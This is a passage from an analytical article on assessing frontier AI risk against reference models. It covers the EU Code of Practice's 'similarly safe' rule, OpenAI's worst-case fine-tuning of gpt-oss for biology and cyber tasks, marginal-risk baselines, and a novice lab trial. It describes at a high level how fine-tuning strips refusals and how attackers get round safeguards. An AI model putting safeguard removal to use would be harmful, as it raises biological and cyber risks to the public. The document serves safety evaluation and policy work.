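If the reference model is safe only because of its safeguards, a new model with the same score is not necessarily as safe. Suppose the reference model can solve 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but its filters block nearly all such requests. A new model that also solves 60% is as safe only if the filters work equally well for it, so the developer has to test them again with the new model.

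The Forum recommends tests of basic abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding, because these correlate with performance in many specialised fields, so the developer doesn't have to test every dangerous skill exhaustively. But two models can do equally well on general tests while one is much better in a narrow, dangerous field, so developers also use more specific tests. The Forum's examples include LAB-Bench for practical biology research and SWE-bench for software engineering.

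The tests must also be hard enough that neither model scores near 100%. To save time, a developer may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results come close to a level of concern.

Errors in measuring the reference matter as much as errors in measuring the new model. If the reference model's training data included the test questions, its score is too high and the new model looks safer than it is. The Forum advises developers to check for this and to compare models at similar stages of development. It also warns that developers run and score the same benchmark differently, so a company shouldn't copy a competitor's published score if it can run the competitor's model itself.

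The Forum considers a relative assessment usually enough for models well behind the frontier. If the comparison can't rule out a dangerous capability, the developer can test the model for a specific skill that attackers lack, or simulate a large part of an attack with human participants.

### The European Union's reference-model rule

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, a favourable comparison gives a model a formal status that reduces the company's duties. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

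The rule is in Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set three conditions for a "safe reference model" and three for a model that is "similarly safe or safer":

| | Safe reference model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, with acceptable risks and a report to the EU's AI Office | After looking for risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm |
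| 2 | The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and access to tools | It scores no higher than the reference on any relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error |
| 3 | There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable | No known difference from the reference could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher |

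A company applies these conditions separately to each systemic risk, so a model may have the status for biological weapons but not for cyber attacks.

A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. The main evidence that it is safe may then be that there are no reasonable grounds to doubt it. This is much weaker evidence than a completed assessment when the model has strong capabilities and has had little testing.

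The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models. It assumes the same for another developer's model if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. This excludes most competitors' closed models, and even a downloadable model may not qualify if its developer has published little else about it. The reference will therefore usually be one of the company's own models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. The talk suggests that the company could demonstrate the safety of Opus and apply similar safeguards to Sonnet.

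The rule could matter more as the number of powerful models grows. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's lead drafters say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that the AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations may cover hundreds of models within a few years.

#### How close the scores must be

The benchmark condition is strict if a company reads it literally. Suppose a new model and its reference are equally capable, and the company compares them on ten independent benchmarks. The new model has about a 50% chance of scoring higher on each one. It meets the condition only if it scores no higher on any of the ten, which has a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰, or 0.1%. The allowance for a negligible margin of error prevents most such failures. Companies may also disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially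 increase the risk.

The Code also requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what the company knows about the reference. This margin makes it harder for a model to pass, whereas the allowance makes it easier. The Code gives no number for either. A non-inferiority test with a margin set in advance would satisfy both aims, but companies don't have to use one.

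#### Which duties fall away

| Duty | What a similarly safe or safer model avoids |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | The company need not bring in outside evaluators for that risk |
| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | The company need not give outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards |
| Regular report updates (Measure 7.6) | The company need not update the report every six months, provided that the status covers every systemic risk it has identified |
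| Public transparency (Measure 10.2) | The company need not publish a summary of its report on the model |

The company must still explain to the AI Office, in its report on the model, how both models meet their conditions. It must also update the report if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. But outside evaluators have much less opportunity to discover that the comparison was wrong, so the company's own evidence and the AI Office's reading of it matter more.

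#### When a reference loses its status

If a reference model stops meeting its conditions, the company has six months to either find another suitable reference or apply the whole Code to the model that relied on the old one. Applying the whole Code includes completing the parts of the assessment that the company had skipped.

Suppose researchers discover in March that a reference model can help novices make a weapon, and the company has accepted two other models because they scored no higher than it did. The company would have until September to re-establish the formal basis for accepting them. But the discovery is a reason to doubt that the two models are safe, so the company may have to act much sooner. Under Measure 4.2, it can't simply continue with a model whose risks it no longer considers acceptable, and may need to restrict or withdraw it.

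Appendix 2 doesn't expressly prevent a model accepted as similarly safe from becoming a reference itself, if it has also completed the required assessment. Small increases in risk could then add up, unless the company always compared new models with the original reference. The Code's separate limits on acceptable risk also protect against this, if the company tests against them carefully.

### Four answers about gpt-oss

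*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of reference can change a conclusion. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its researchers used reinforcement learning to make one version of the model as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

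For biology, the results support four different descriptions of the fine-tuned model:

| Reference | Result for the fine-tuned model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The safety-trained gpt-oss | Rises from 0% to above the experts' 20% on Gryphon Free Response, a test of planning biological threats | Far more dangerous than ordinary use suggests |
| Human experts | Above them on Gryphon Free Response, below them at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Better at some tasks, worse at others |
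| OpenAI's closed o3 model | One point higher on a test of practical knowledge, lower on OpenAI's other biology tests | Mostly below a model that OpenAI had judged below its High danger threshold |
| Other open models | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing, averaged over four external tests | A small addition to what anyone could download |

The rise from 0% mostly reflects refusals by the safety-trained model. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement across the biology tests partly to removing refusals and partly to greater capability.

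#### What the comparison with o3 leaves out

On four external tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from new technology, the fine-tuned model and o3 scored about equally on average. This still supports the view that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High threshold, if OpenAI was right to classify o3 as below that threshold.

The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence about the effect of releasing the weights. For biology, OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of o3, which the public could not use. Wallace and colleagues chose this version to approximate the most an attacker could get from o3 by evading its safeguards. If the safeguards worked well, attackers could get much less than this from o3, and an open model of similar ability would add more than the comparison suggests.

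Suppose a closed model solves 60% of dangerous tasks without safeguards, but attackers can get it to solve only 15% with safeguards on. A downloadable model that solves 50% once someone removes its refusals scores 10 points below the closed model without safeguards, but lets attackers solve 35 percentage points more of the tasks than they could with the safeguarded model. The developer of a closed model can also add safeguards later or withdraw it, as OpenAI can with o3, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

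#### What the comparison with open models leaves out

The other open models are a better reference for what attackers could already do, but Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune them the way they fine-tuned gpt-oss. The other models' scores therefore understate what an attacker could get from them. As a result, the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, which makes the study cautious in this respect.

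The results also varied by test. On Gryphon Free Response, the differences between the fine-tuned model and three other open models were within the noise. On TroubleshootingBench, both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss were significantly better than the other open models. This test is small, with 52 questions about errors in laboratory procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that were not available online. But models are less likely to have seen its answers in training, and it covers practical knowledge that a novice would find hard to look up. Someone who considers such knowledge the main obstacle to an attack could reasonably conclude that gpt-oss added more than the average suggests.

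The reference also changed during the study. Two of the other open models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so DeepSeek was the only open-model reference in those tests. Including a stronger new model would have reduced how much gpt-oss appeared to add, even though gpt-oss itself was unchanged.

#### The cyber results

In the cyberattack tests, fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level competition problems only slightly, within the confidence intervals. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on these problems. On five simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints.

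Evaluators can learn little from a tie at zero about which model is more capable, since one could be close to succeeding and another nowhere near. The absolute result, that none of the models could complete these attacks unaided in the conditions tested, is more useful. It is evidence against a serious danger whichever model the evaluator chooses as the reference.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. They also warned that developers should consider absolute risk, because risk could reach a dangerous level over a series of releases without a clear jump at any one of them.

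### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to that of a stated reference condition:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the reference condition

People can agree on the level of risk with a model and still disagree about its marginal risk, because they subtract different baselines. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, distinguish pre-AI baselines, which represent a world without AI models, from post-AI baselines, which include the models people already have.

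Suppose 6% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the internet alone, 15% with the best existing model and 18% with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is 12 points against the pre-AI baseline, which measures how much AI, including the new model, has changed the danger. It is 3 points against the post-AI baseline, which measures how much this release would change it.

#### The case for a moving baseline

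A post-AI baseline moves whenever someone releases a stronger model. The main argument for accepting this is that a model can't add what is already available. In the example, withholding the new model would prevent a rise of 3 points, not 12. If the model would also help doctors or people defending computer networks, blocking it to prevent the full 12-point rise would give up those benefits for protection that withholding it can't provide.

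The Code of Practice uses similar reasoning for security. Under Commitment 6, as Samwald and colleagues define it, a company doesn't have to follow the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. A thief who stole the weaker model would gain little, because they could already download a more capable one. But each stronger open release can exempt more closed models from these measures, even if the closed models' capabilities have not changed.

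#### What equal scores can miss

A new model that scores lower than an existing one can still add to the danger if it solves different tasks. Suppose the existing model solves 40 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 38, but they have only 25 in common. An attacker who can use both can solve 40 + 38 − 25 = 53 tasks, which is 13 more than before. Evaluators would miss this addition if they compared only total scores, so they need the results for each task. Before attributing the 13 extra tasks to the new model, they should retest the existing model on them in case it failed some by chance.

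The Frontier Model Forum raises a related problem with testing models in isolation. An attacker could combine a model that is good at generating ideas with one that is good at carrying them out, and so overcome an obstacle that neither can overcome alone. Wallace and colleagues point out that models with similar scores may differ in how easily people can fine-tune or run them and in how often they make things up. A model that matches an existing one but runs on a cheap laptop would give many more people the same ability.

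The argument also requires the reference model to remain available. If that model is a hosted service, its provider might improve its safeguards or shut it down next month, whereas releasing an equally capable open model now would make the ability permanently available. The open model's marginal risk could therefore be close to zero on the day of release and large a month later.

### How small steps become a large rise

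Suppose three companies, A, B and C, take turns releasing open models. Each company releases a new model only if it scores no more than 5 percentage points above the strongest model already available. The strongest model at the start scores 20%, and experts consider a score of 40% dangerous.

| Release | Company | Score | Rise above the strongest earlier model | Rise above the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
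| 1 | A | 24% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2 | B | 28% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 3 | C | 32% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 4 | A | 36% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 5 | B | 40% | 4 points | 20 points |
| 6 | C | 44% | 4 points | 24 points |

Every release passes, including the two that reach or exceed the dangerous level. If S₀ is the starting score and Sₙ is the score of the nth release, the small steps add up to the whole rise:

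(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) = Sₙ − S₀

Each company can truthfully report that it added only a few points, while nobody reports the sum. The same happens with proportional increases, since six releases that each raise the expected harm by 20% together roughly triple it (1.2⁶ ≈ 3).

Companies that also compared each model with their own earlier ones would notice sooner. A's second model is 12 points above its first, three times the rise A sees when it compares the model with the market. That difference should prompt a closer assessment at the fourth release, before any model has reached 40%.

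Models become references for later ones, as gpt-oss-120b did for Code World Model. If marginal risk were measured only against the strongest open model, a new model that matched gpt-oss-120b on virology questions would count as adding none, even though gpt-oss-120b had already far outscored the human experts.

#### Clauses that refer to competitors

GovAI has analysed clauses in some developers' safety frameworks that take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, for example, lets the company adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do this only if it judges that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

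The last condition matters because companies respond to each other. Suppose companies A and B both have clauses that let them match the weaker company's safeguards. If B relaxes its safeguards, A can follow, and any further reduction by one allows the other to reduce its safeguards too. If A must stay more protective than B, it can move towards B's level but not reach it, and its weaker safeguards don't give B a reason to go lower. This slows the decline, but a third company with almost no safeguards could still lead both A and B to weaken theirs.

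The judgement about overall risk also depends on the baseline. A company will usually find less added risk if it measures from after the competitor's release than from before it. Outsiders can check the decision only if the company says which baseline it used.

#### Reporting both baselines

One proposed remedy is to report a model's marginal risk against both a moving baseline and a fixed one. For the sixth release in the table, C would report a rise of 4 points over the strongest available model and 24 points over the starting model. C can use the smaller figure to estimate the immediate effect of its decision. Governments and other developers can use the larger one to see how much the danger has grown since the series began, for example when deciding how much to spend on defences.

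The fixed baseline could be an early open model with preserved weights, if researchers elicit its capabilities as well as they elicit the new model's.

Even with both figures reported, it's unclear whether C should release its model. Releasing it would raise the danger a little further, but if C withholds it, the public can still use B's, which has already reached 40%. An absolute threshold would make the decision clear, but the first company to apply it would be at a disadvantage because its competitors may continue. A limit on the cumulative rise would work better if it applied to every company.

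Another remedy is to restrict which models can serve as a reference. The Code's rule for similarly safe models does this, so a competitor's reckless release would not normally qualify. But a downloadable model can trigger the security exemption even if nobody has judged that model safe.

### A control group without AI

Measuring how much AI helps people compared with a world without it requires a control group, not just another model. The Frontier Model Forum describes controlled trials in which some participants use an AI model and others use existing tools such as internet search. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, apart from access to the model, so the difference in their results estimates how much the model helps.

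*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. The tasks represented steps in producing a virus from its genetic material. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without. The difference is −1.4 points, with a 95% interval, calculated using a method suited to small counts, of about −10 to +7 points. The success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth of the control group's rate to nearly three times that rate. The trial found no evidence that AI increased completion, but its results are also consistent with AI having doubled it.

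If AI had truly doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had about a 25% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that to 80% would have required more than 300 people in each group.

The results for individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at them. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. This difference is not significant either, but the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than the completion rates alone suggest, though it is still plausible that AI gave no benefit.

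The trial also shows why a high benchmark score doesn't by itself imply a high marginal risk. Models can outperform experts on written questions about laboratory work, but a novice still has to ask the right questions, recognise bad advice and carry out the steps by hand. The result applies to the novices and tasks in the trial and to the models of mid-2025, so it doesn't show what experienced biologists could do with the same models, or what novices could do with the stronger models released since.

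#### Using the control group again

A later team testing a 2026 model needs a new control group, recruited at the same time as the participants who use the model and given the same tasks. The team can't simply compare those participants' results with the earlier control group's 6.6%, because the new participants might have more experience, better instructions or a different laboratory.

The team also has to decide what counts as the internet without AI. Search engines now often answer questions with AI, and participants may have learned from AI before the trial began. If the control group can use these answers, it no longer represents a world without AI and is closer to a post-AI baseline. If the team blocks them, the control group is closer to a pre-AI baseline, which no longer matches conditions outside the laboratory. The team should therefore record exactly which tools it allowed.

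A trial could measure both baselines at once by giving one group of participants the internet alone, another the internet with the best existing model, and a third the internet with the new model. In the earlier example, their success rates were 6%, 15% and 18%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a team would need about 110 people in each group if the rates were 6% and 18%, but about 2,400 in each if they were 15% and 18%. Trials of a practical size could therefore detect the total effect of AI but miss all the small increases from one model to the next that produced it.
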